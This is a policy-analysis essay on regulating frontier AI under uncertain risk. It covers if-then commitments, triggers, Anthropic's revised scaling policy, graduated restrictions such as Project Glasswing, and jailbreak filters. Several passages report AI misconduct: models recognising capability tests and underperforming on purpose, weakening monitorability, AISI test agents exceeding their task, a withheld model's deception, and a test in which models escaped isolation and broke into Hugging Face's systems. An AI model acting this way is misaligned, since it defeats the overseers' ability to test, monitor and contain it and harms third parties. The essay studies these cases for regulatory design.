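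Some regulators already use limited trials called regulatory sandboxes. Kaivanto explains that restricting a trial's length and scale limits the harm from a mistake, so the regulator can observe the results before deciding. He doubts that this works for general-purpose models, because they have too many uses. That is a good objection to approving a whole model based on a sandbox trial, but a trial could still help a regulator decide about one use.

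### Evidence that arrives too late

The benefit of waiting also depends on whether the evidence will still apply when it arrives. When Anthropic (2026) announced changes to its safety policy in February, it wrote that it had supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk because quick tests no longer settled whether its models were safe. The results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

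*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) illustrates the problem. In this trial, novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks with either an AI model or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. When the results came out in February 2026, the models were more than half a year old.

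Computer-based tests are faster than laboratory trials but may give different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Answering questions correctly is easier than making an experiment work, so this finding would be compatible with a smaller benefit in a laboratory trial. A regulator that relied only on the computer-based test might therefore overestimate the danger. Waiting for the laboratory trial would give a more realistic answer, but about an older model.

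A regulator that waits for a slow study is more likely to get a usable reason to restrict the newest model than a usable reason to leave it alone, because the study will have tested an older model. If it shows that last year's model gave dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too unless its safeguards are better. But the successor might give dangerous help even if last year's model did not.

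This can reverse the decision in the two-period example. Suppose the study still has a 60 percent chance of reaching an answer, but only a third of its favourable answers apply to the model then in use. The chance of clearing a safe model falls to 20 percent, and waiting is the better choice only if less than 3.8 percent of the danger falls in the first year. Faster studies would help. Testing several generations of models in the same way would also help, because researchers could then estimate how quickly the danger is changing.

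### Waiting that buys something

A regulator that waits without commissioning any research may learn nothing. In the two-period example, if there is no chance of an answer, the expected saving is zero because the regulator will pay for the intervention a year later anyway. It gains only the use of the money for that year. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* argues that delay is better only if it is expected to lead to a better-informed decision or a more beneficial action, and warns that people who delay can miss a window in which acting would have worked.

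Funding research can make the same wait worthwhile. If a $1 billion research programme raised the chance of an answer from 60 to 80 percent, the expected saving would rise by $3.8 billion. But the research must be able to change the decision. Before the wait begins, the regulator should be able to name the study, the results that would lead it to restrict or clear the model, and what it will do if the results are inconclusive.

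Waiting can also give society time to prepare, even if researchers learn nothing about the model. Software companies can repair known flaws, hospitals can practise working without their computers, and governments can improve their ability to detect an outbreak. In the example, suppose that $1 billion of preparation halves the loss from any catastrophe during the year. The saving from waiting falls to $10.4 billion, but the expected loss also halves, so waiting is worthwhile if up to 20.8 percent of the danger falls in that year. The preparation would have to take effect quickly, since a vaccine factory that opens in three years would be too late to help.

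Gans treats such preparation as insurance and notes that it can partly replace learning, because there is less reason to find out about a harm that would do little damage. Preparation is also useful if the regulator holds the model back. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems asked developers to use the time to develop shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. Such protocols could make later models safer even if nobody learned during the pause how dangerous the current ones were. If developers had done nothing with the time, the pause would only have postponed the same decision.

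## Writing the trigger of an if-then rule

A regulator that waits for better evidence can decide in advance how it will respond when that evidence arrives. An if-then commitment is a promise or rule of this kind, under which safeguards Y must be in place if a model reaches capability X. The trigger is the observable condition that puts the requirement into effect, and a badly chosen trigger can cause either wrongful intervention or wrongful inaction.

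### The parts of an if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained how they work in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to commit mass murder. A model that gave that expertise to anyone who asked could greatly increase the number of possible attackers.

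| Part | Karnofsky's example | What bad drafting could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Many more people become able to make a weapon of mass destruction | Leave the real danger uncovered |
| Capability threshold | The model gives a malicious novice a substantial chance of success | Catch any model that knows some biology |
| Test | A harmless task of similar difficulty, or a quicker approximation | Flag safe models or miss dangerous ones |
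| Required safeguards | Determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the weights | Demand too little, or more than anyone can build |
| If safeguards are late | The developer does not release or even store the model | Let the developer go ahead anyway |
| Escape clause | The developer may stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building a more capable model | Release everyone as soon as competition gets intense |

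The wording of the threshold determines which models the rule covers. Karnofsky suggests that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10 percent for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Lowering the figure to 1 percent would extend the rule to weaker models, so it would miss fewer dangerous models but restrict more safe ones.

### Between early restriction and late reaction

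Under Karnofsky's proposal, developers of dangerous models need safeguards before release, while developers of weak models pay for little more than testing. This avoids both restricting every model now and waiting for a disaster before acting. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can support the same rule. Those who expect them soon think the safeguards will be required soon, and those who think they will arrive late, if at all, expect the rule to cost little.

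The commitment also gives a company a reason to prepare. Strong security for model weights takes a long time to build, so a company that expects to reach the threshold in two years has to start hiring now.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looks for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He excludes threats that society can contain after the first incidents. If a model helped criminals commit fraud, for example, banks might improve their defences before the losses became very large. He also sees no need for a trigger where safeguards are cheap, because developers can adopt them as soon as the risk seems plausible.

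The compromise depends on a test that detects the dangerous capability in time and doesn't flag models that lack it. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to completely rule out such a capability in a model. People who think the danger is huge and imminent may therefore find his framework too lenient.

### Four kinds of trigger

Nobody can observe a dangerous capability directly, so a rule needs a measurable proxy for it. The main candidates are the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, test results and incidents.

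| Trigger | Typical error | How a developer could game it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Catches large safe models and misses small dangerous ones | Improve the model after the main training run, or train it on a larger model's answers | Fast, because training becomes more efficient |
| Developer revenue | Catches rich firms with safe models and misses poor firms with dangerous ones | Put the model in a separate company | Slowly, though a growing industry brings in more firms |
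| Capability test | Either error, depending on the test | Test half-heartedly, or train the model to do badly | Fast, because new models pass old tests |
| Incident | Misses the first harm | Avoid looking for incidents or reporting them | Slowly |

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so a compute trigger can apply before anyone has a dangerous model. But the trigger measures only how much compute training uses, which is loosely related to danger. In one example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), training methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 100 units of compute today would take about 11 in two years, and a trigger fixed at 100 would not apply to it. The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rule would then cover many more developers.

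Revenue is an even weaker sign of danger, since a start-up can publish a model's weights before it has any customers. A revenue trigger is more useful for limiting decision costs, because it spares small firms the paperwork.

Incident triggers suit harms that people can recover from. In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring and reassessed the design of the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes, after which the institute resumed most of its testing. Because AISI had named the conditions in advance, it was clear what would end the pause. An incident trigger would be far less useful against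 an engineered epidemic, because the first incident could itself be catastrophic.

A rule could respond to near misses instead, but these are hard to interpret. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic blocked several accounts for using its models in ways that could support bioweapons. This is a reason to worry about users' intentions, but it does not show how much the models helped them.

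Regulators can also combine triggers. Compute could determine which developers have to test their models, and the test results could determine which models need safeguards. If the compute threshold is too low, some safe developers pay for a test they didn't need, but if it is too high, nobody tests a dangerous model. The threshold should therefore be fairly low, as long as testing is cheap compared with the safeguards.

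### What a test can and cannot detect

The most direct test of Karnofsky's example would be to see whether novices could make and release a weapon with the model's help, which would be far too dangerous. Researchers can substitute a harmless laboratory task, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI and advise novices by chat, then ask a real model the novices' questions and compare its answers with the expert's. The most common tests are simpler, such as questions about biology or chemistry.

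Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but passing is only weak evidence of danger, because answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice through a whole project. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent of models are dangerous and that all of these pass an easy test. If half the safe models also pass, a pass raises the probability of danger to 2 percent and a fail reduces it to zero. The same test becomes almost useless once 95 percent of safe models pass, because a pass then leaves the probability at about 1 percent and hardly any model fails.

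Karnofsky wants each threshold to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that developers could in principle run within about a year. A model that passed might still be harmless, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. He thinks they should then arguably assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

The test result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Poor prompts or missing tools can hide what a model can do, which leads to wrongful inaction. A model can also solve the test problems because it memorised similar ones during training, which leads to wrongful intervention.

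A model that recognises a capability test could do badly on purpose, and the rule would then never apply to it. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

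In the worked example for setting a threshold, the test caught 90 percent of dangerous models, and the expected cost of errors was about $4 billion per model. If a third of the models it would have caught hid their abilities, it would catch only 60 percent, and the cost would rise to about $10 billion. Alarms would fall only from 1,080 to 1,050 in every 10,000 models, so the regulator would be unlikely to notice.

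More realistic tests should help, because inconsistent data or tool responses can show a model that it is being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI notes. Monitoring after release is another check, but AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

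### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023 and that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic still called it a "public commitment" in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to hold back models capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards.

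Anthropic loosened several parts of the trigger long before it gave up that commitment. In October 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often, and instead required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It also lengthened one interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test well. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. A forum post, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

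Some of these changes had sensible reasons, since a badly chosen test can cause either error. But each change also gave the company more discretion over whether it had reached a threshold.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters for dangerous requests about biology, because it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Karnofsky, who had joined the company by then, calls this range, where neither case is strong, the grey zone.

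In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy removed the implied promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry.

### Why the promise to pause went

Karnofsky led the rewriting and defends it. He once imagined that a company reaching a danger threshold would also have the evidence to persuade governments to act. He came to doubt this because of the grey zone, in which a company may lose confidence in its models' safety years before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks that pausing alone during that period would look like a false alarm and would help rivals raise money and hire staff.

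He also describes a distortion in how Anthropic assessed itself. Declaring that a model had reached one of the next thresholds could have forced the company to pause alone, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capability or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable judgements, but outsiders have little way to check.

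Some of the later safeguards were also out of reach. The old policy seemed to require protecting model weights from state-backed thieves. A report by RAND, a research organisation, which Anthropic cites, concluded that the highest standard of such security is not currently possible. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without something close to a pause.

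Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The grey zone explains why a pause might fail to persuade governments, but it doesn't by itself justify releasing a model that nobody can show is safe. That justification also depends on the claim that rivals would do at least as much harm if Anthropic stopped, which is hard to test and convenient for Anthropic. The point about distorted self-assessment is more useful to a regulator because it applies to any rule that lets a developer decide whether its own model has reached the trigger.

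### Can a company bind itself?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objects that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. In his view, a pause always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise counts a promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned.

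Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and that this revision took him about a year of effort. He also thinks the old policy worked mainly by making a safety goal public, so that missing it would embarrass the company. He credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that are hard to circumvent. Habryka doubts that such filters would delay a serious attacker for long.

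The policy seems to have led Anthropic to build safeguards it might not have built otherwise. But the company withdrew the most expensive part of the promise before it had to keep it. A legislature can use such policies to learn which safeguards are practical, but it shouldn't count on them to stop a developer when stopping would be very costly.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, point out that Anthropic's promise had an escape clause from the start. In 2023, the clause covered an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version was much broader, applying if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if rivals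 tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about the risks. They prefer the third option, partly because they never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy only the weaker commitments, and that Anthropic largely assesses its own work.

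In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Both conditions are hard to verify, and neither applies in the most likely case, a close race in which some competitors are careless. The board can change the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, and it doesn't have to publish the change before the day it takes effect.

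The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to write. Anthropic has revised it repeatedly since adding it in 2024. In the July version, one way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The threshold does not apply if AI only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Someone therefore has to judge why progress sped up. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

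Anthropic did later hold models back without a binding promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic was willing to pause, but a rule has to work for developers that are not.

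### Which way to lean in the grey zone

The trigger determines whether a rule requires safeguards for models that nobody has shown to be either dangerous or safe. These models are exempt if the rule applies only to models shown to be dangerous, but covered if it applies to every model that the developer has not shown to be safe. Anthropic recommends something close to the second, stricter version for the whole industry, since it wants developers to make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely.

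The right default depends on how much the safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests leave a 5 percent probability of danger and that a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. A filter that costs $100 million and prevents half the harm is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.01 percent. A long pause by one developer might cost $100 billion and prevent only a tenth of the harm, because rivals would release similar models, so it would be worthwhile only above 50 percent. The rule should therefore require the filter unless the developer can show that the model is safe, but require much stronger evidence of danger before imposing the pause.

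A law that bound every developer would change the second calculation, because the pause would have greater drawbacks but would also prevent much more of the harm. This is the main reason an argument against one developer pausing alone is not an argument against a legal duty to pause.

An escape clause needs a default too. If it takes effect whenever a developer believes a rival is being careless, it will release everyone from the rule during a race, when the rule matters most. With no escape clause, careful developers may stop while careless ones continue. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggested that a developer using such a clause tell its employees, board and the authorities that it is doing so and that its work is no longer safe. A legal version could also require evidence about the rival and end the exemption after a few months unless the developer proves its case again.

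### How far below the danger level to act

A trigger at the danger level is too late, because the developer still has to build the safeguards. The trigger needs a buffer below that level to cover the progress models make between tests and during that work. Anthropic measures this progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of training. In its example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year. If developers test every six months and need another six to build the safeguards, the trigger should be at a ninth of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

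The 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer, which would cover about ten months of such growth. If a model just missed the trigger and the next test came six months later, the company would have less than four months to prepare. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair criticism of the number, but without a number set in advance, a developer can decide after seeing the result that the margin was large enough. A rule could instead require a set number of months of warning and have the tester use recent progress to estimate the buffer needed.

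A larger buffer also has the drawback of triggering the rule earlier for safe models. Putting safeguards in place faster and testing more often allow a smaller buffer, although Anthropic's experience suggests that very frequent tests may be lower in quality.

### Who should run the test

Even an honest developer may set the threshold in the wrong place. Suppose that a pause would cost the developer $10 billion and that a catastrophe would destroy the company, worth $90 billion. Counting only its own losses, the developer should pause once the probability of danger reaches 10 percent. If the pause would cost society $20 billion and the catastrophe $2 trillion, society would want a pause at 1 percent. When the probability is between 1 and 10 percent, the developer has a reason to find that its model has not reached the trigger.

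The tester should therefore not lose money when a model reaches the trigger. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are a good start, since they exclude people with a financial interest in the company and organisations whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic is required to commission a full review only if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated research and omits important information, or if Anthropic's oversight trust asks for one.

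Outside testers may have the opposite bias if they expect blame for a disaster and none for a needless delay. They also need the developer's help to get the best performance out of a model. The developer's staff could help run the test while someone else decides whether the model has reached the trigger.

### Safeguards that can be ready in time

Karnofsky concludes that a commitment works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic now publishes such targets, though it does not promise to delay a model if it misses them. One target was to build an internal system that finds ways around its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this target in October 2026, almost three months early. This is the company's own assessment, but the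 target was specific enough for an outsider to check.

Achievable safeguards may still be too weak for the danger. If a model's weights would be catastrophic in the hands of a hostile state, and no company can prevent such a state from stealing them, a rule that requires adequate security is in effect a ban. A legislature may have good reason to want a ban, but it should estimate the resulting losses when it writes the rule, because lawmakers who expected only to require better security are likely to abandon the rule when a model reaches the trigger.

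## Scaling the restriction to the evidence

An if-then rule has to specify when a restriction starts and how severe it is. If the only options are full release and a full ban, a regulator must treat a model that raises slight suspicion the same as one that is almost certainly dangerous. A graduated response is a set of restrictions that tighten or loosen as evidence of danger changes.

In the illustrative example used to set the threshold, a wrongful hold costs $20 billion and a catastrophe costs $2 trillion. When the probability of danger is about 1 percent, the expected loss is about $20 billion whether the regulator holds the model or releases it. A third option is to limit the model to vetted users. If this costs $2 billion when the model is safe and prevents 80 percent of the loss when it is dangerous, the expected loss at 1 percent falls to about $6 billion. With these figures, release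 is best below a probability of about 0.12 percent, the limits are best from there up to about 4.3 percent, and a full hold is best above that.

### The steps between release and withdrawal

| Step | Evidence that should bring it in | Evidence that should lift it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | A capability near the danger level, or early signs of misuse | A long quiet period under monitors that reliably catch staged attacks | Yes, within days |
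| Blocking some uses | Dangerous ability in one field, such as hacking | Proof that the blocked answers add little to what people can get elsewhere | Yes, by changing a filter |
| Release to vetted users only | Dangerous ability that defenders also need, and filters that are not yet reliable | Filters that withstand expert attack | Yes, by admitting more users |
| Temporary hold | A serious alarm that another test could soon confirm or refute | A clean result from a different kind of test | Yes, but nobody gets the lost time back |
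| Withdrawal | Serious harm in use, or a broken safeguard with no quick repair | A repair that independent testers confirm | Yes for a hosted model, though some customers will have left |

A regulator can combine these steps and take them in any order. After a severe alarm, it may start with a temporary hold and then loosen the restriction. The mild steps can begin automatically when a test result comes in, because a mistake does little harm and is easy to correct.

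Publishing a model's weights is the one step that nobody can undo, so it should come last and require the strongest evidence. Before publication, testers should also examine the model without its safeguards.

Recalls can come too late even for a physical product. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, describes an American company that in 1937 sold a liquid medicine containing a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect it, but more than 100 people had died by the time it recovered the remaining 234 gallons. Even a much faster recall would fail for published model weights, because there is no limited stock to collect.

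### A second test before the full hold

In the base case of the worked example, the regulator holds every model that sets off an alarm, at an expected cost of $3.98 billion per model. Suppose instead that the regulator imposes only the $2 billion limits after a first alarm, then tests the model again and imposes the full hold if there is a second alarm. The second test also catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If the errors of the two tests are independent, a safe model that fails the first is no more likely than other safe models to fail the second. The table shows what happens to 10,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous.

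| Model and test results | Number of models | Loss for each | Share of the average cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, two alarms | 99 | $20 billion | $0.20 billion |
| Safe, alarm then clean | 891 | $2 billion | $0.18 billion |
| Safe, clean first result | 8,910 | None | None |
| Dangerous, two alarms | 81 | None | None |
| Dangerous, alarm then clean | 9 | $400 billion | $0.36 billion |
| Dangerous, clean first result | 10 | $2 trillion | $2 billion |
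| **All models** | **10,000** | | **$2.74 billion** |

The expected cost falls by about $1.24 billion because 891 safe models face limits instead of a hold. The saving would be larger if nine dangerous models did not also avoid the hold.

If the second test repeats the first one's errors, it flags all 990 safe models again, the regulator holds them all, and the cost returns to $3.98 billion. This could easily happen if both tests use similar questions or the model recognises both as tests. If the second test wrongly flagged only half of the safe models that had failed the first, and still caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones, the cost would be $3.45 billion. A second test should therefore use a different method and preferably be run by a different team.

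The second test should also come soon. If no more evidence is coming, the 8.3 percent probability of danger after an alarm is high enough to justify a full hold. A regulator that imposed the limits and never ran the second test would face an expected cost of $5.8 billion per model, more than if it had held every flagged model. Even with the second test, starting with limits is better than an immediate hold only if less than about 38 percent of the danger occurs before the result arrives. If the test takes only a few weeks, a temporary hold until it is done may be better still.

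$2 billion of the cost comes from dangerous models that pass the first test and never take the second, whether or not the errors are independent. The regulator could give every model both tests, limit those with one alarm and hold those with two. If the errors are independent, the expected cost would fall to about $1.47 billion, plus the cost of the extra tests. A regulator that gives the second test only to models that already look suspicious may therefore spend less on testing but face a higher total cost.

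### Mythos Preview and its vetted users

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only vetted users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it did not make the model generally available because of this large increase in capabilities. According to its *Project Glasswing*, the users were launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program".

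*Project Glasswing* combined two of the steps. According to a summary by hugobowne, automated classifiers monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests. This is sensible where vetting works, because security staff need the answers that a public filter would have to refuse.

Graduated steps are useful only if a threshold covers the danger in question. The newsletter Hybrid Horizons points out that Anthropic's own scaling policy did not require the restriction on Mythos Preview. The company still rated catastrophic risk as low, and the model had not reached the policy's thresholds for automated research or for biological and chemical weapons. A government that had copied those thresholds into law would have had no basis for restricting the model.

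Anthropic loosened the limits after eight weeks. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company extended access to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, provided each first met security requirements. Anthropic set a much harder condition for general access to the same hacking abilities. It required safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

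Outsiders had trouble judging whether all this was necessary. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who complained that nobody outside could evaluate such a powerful model. That was only partly right, because the British government's testers had access. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The evaluation was a second test of the kind the worked example needs, run by people who did not work for the developer.

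In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record in May was 262 percent above the 2025 level. But the programme had paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

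Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, and that wide release would probably have forced software makers to repair flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. These findings support some restriction, but they do not give the probability of a catastrophe, so they cannot settle whether the restriction was too strict or too mild. The seven-month lead suggests that the limits could be useful for about that long, since other developers' models would be expected to reach similar skill around then.

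The review identifies two flaws in past comparisons that a second test could repeat. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5, but they had used an earlier, much weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum. A regulator that treated these results as reliable might have lifted the limits by mistake.

### The safety margin in Fable 5's filters

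A week after it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but Fable 5 has filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. The public thus got most of the model's abilities without its most dangerous ones.

These filters include a safety margin, which means they block some harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic says it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards. A minor jailbreak may unlock only requests inside the margin, and those were probably harmless.

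Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. This makes a false alarm less harmful, which justifies blocking requests that are less likely to be dangerous. Suppose that answering a harmful request does $10,000 of damage on average. If a wrongly blocked request costs the user $10, the filter should block anything with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful. If the weaker model's answer reduces the user's loss to $1, that threshold drops to about 0.01 percent.

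The burden falls mainly on programmers and security staff, whose ordinary work looks most like an attack. Some of them defend systems that other people rely on, so the wider the margin in the public version, the more important it is to give vetted users access to the unfiltered one.

Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily others could find them. Such a scale could support a graduated response, with a filter update for a minor jailbreak and withdrawal of the model for a severe one. No graduated response was in place in June, when one reported bypass led to the suspension of the whole model. But the proposal so far specifies a response only for the most severe class, and its drafters sell the models concerned.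 A regulator that adopted the scale would have to attach a response to each level and have someone other than the drafters do the scoring.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox, or supervised trial of limited length and scale, is another intermediate step. In Kaivanto's model, these limits keep the ratio between the expected costs of the two errors in the wait-and-monitor range. By the end of the trial, the regulator and the firm know more about the costs and can change the rule, the product or the business model to avoid a ban.

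Such a trial would suit an AI tool that reads X-rays in ten hospitals, because the number of patients limits the possible harm and doctors can check the results. It would not suit general-purpose models because, as Kaivanto objects, their error costs are too hard to estimate. So a regulator can't tell whether the trial's limits have put the ratio in the wait-and-monitor range.

Limiting the number of users limits the loss only if each user can do limited damage, which is not the case with catastrophic risks. A trial with 1,000 users is less likely than a general release to include someone who would use the model to engineer an epidemic, but that person could kill just as many people. People who would misuse a model are also unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence about how the public would behave.

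Project Glasswing resembles a sandbox, and it avoids part of Kaivanto's objection because it concentrates on one use. Its results show how much the model helps defenders, but they show much less about what attackers would do with it, beyond the fact that there were 10,000 serious flaws to find. Success in such a trial should therefore not count as clearance for general release.

### Steps that never loosen and steps that come too late

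Officials may tighten restrictions more readily than they loosen them, because they fear blame and because restricted use produces less evidence that a model is safe. Vetted users may also come to like having a tool their competitors lack.

A rule can counter this by stating in advance which results will loosen a restriction. In the worked example, an alarm followed by a clean result returns the probability of danger to 1 percent, so the limits should stay. One more independent clean result reduces it to 0.11 percent, just below the level at which the limits are worthwhile, so the regulator should lift them. After two alarms the probability is 45 percent, and the regulator needs two clean results to replace the hold with limits.

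Developers must not be able to repeat a test until they get the result they want. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing each time it takes a test. If the developer can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 65 percent. The regulator should therefore count every attempt.

Steps can also be too slow for the technology. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. After eight weeks, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. At 150 new organisations every eight weeks, it would take about a century to reach 100,000. If the number instead quadrupled every eight weeks, as it did the first time, it would pass 200,000 after about nine more months.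 Vetting every applicant individually is unlikely to keep up with that growth, so such a programme needs a faster procedure for low-risk applicants or a filtered public version that is good enough for most defenders.

### Models that never leave the company

Most of these steps restrict who can use a model after its release and do nothing about harm from a model that only its developer uses. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of this gap. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which had been due in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited the model's high levels of deception and willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

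Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, so they lost only the improvement between the two versions. That improvement may have been substantial, because Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. The same ability makes deception and unauthorised action more dangerous, so it made both wrongly withholding the model and wrongly releasing it more harmful.

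Cancelling a release does not stop employees from using the model. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a recent internal cybersecurity test in which models ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Vetting customers or filtering their requests could not have prevented the break-ins.

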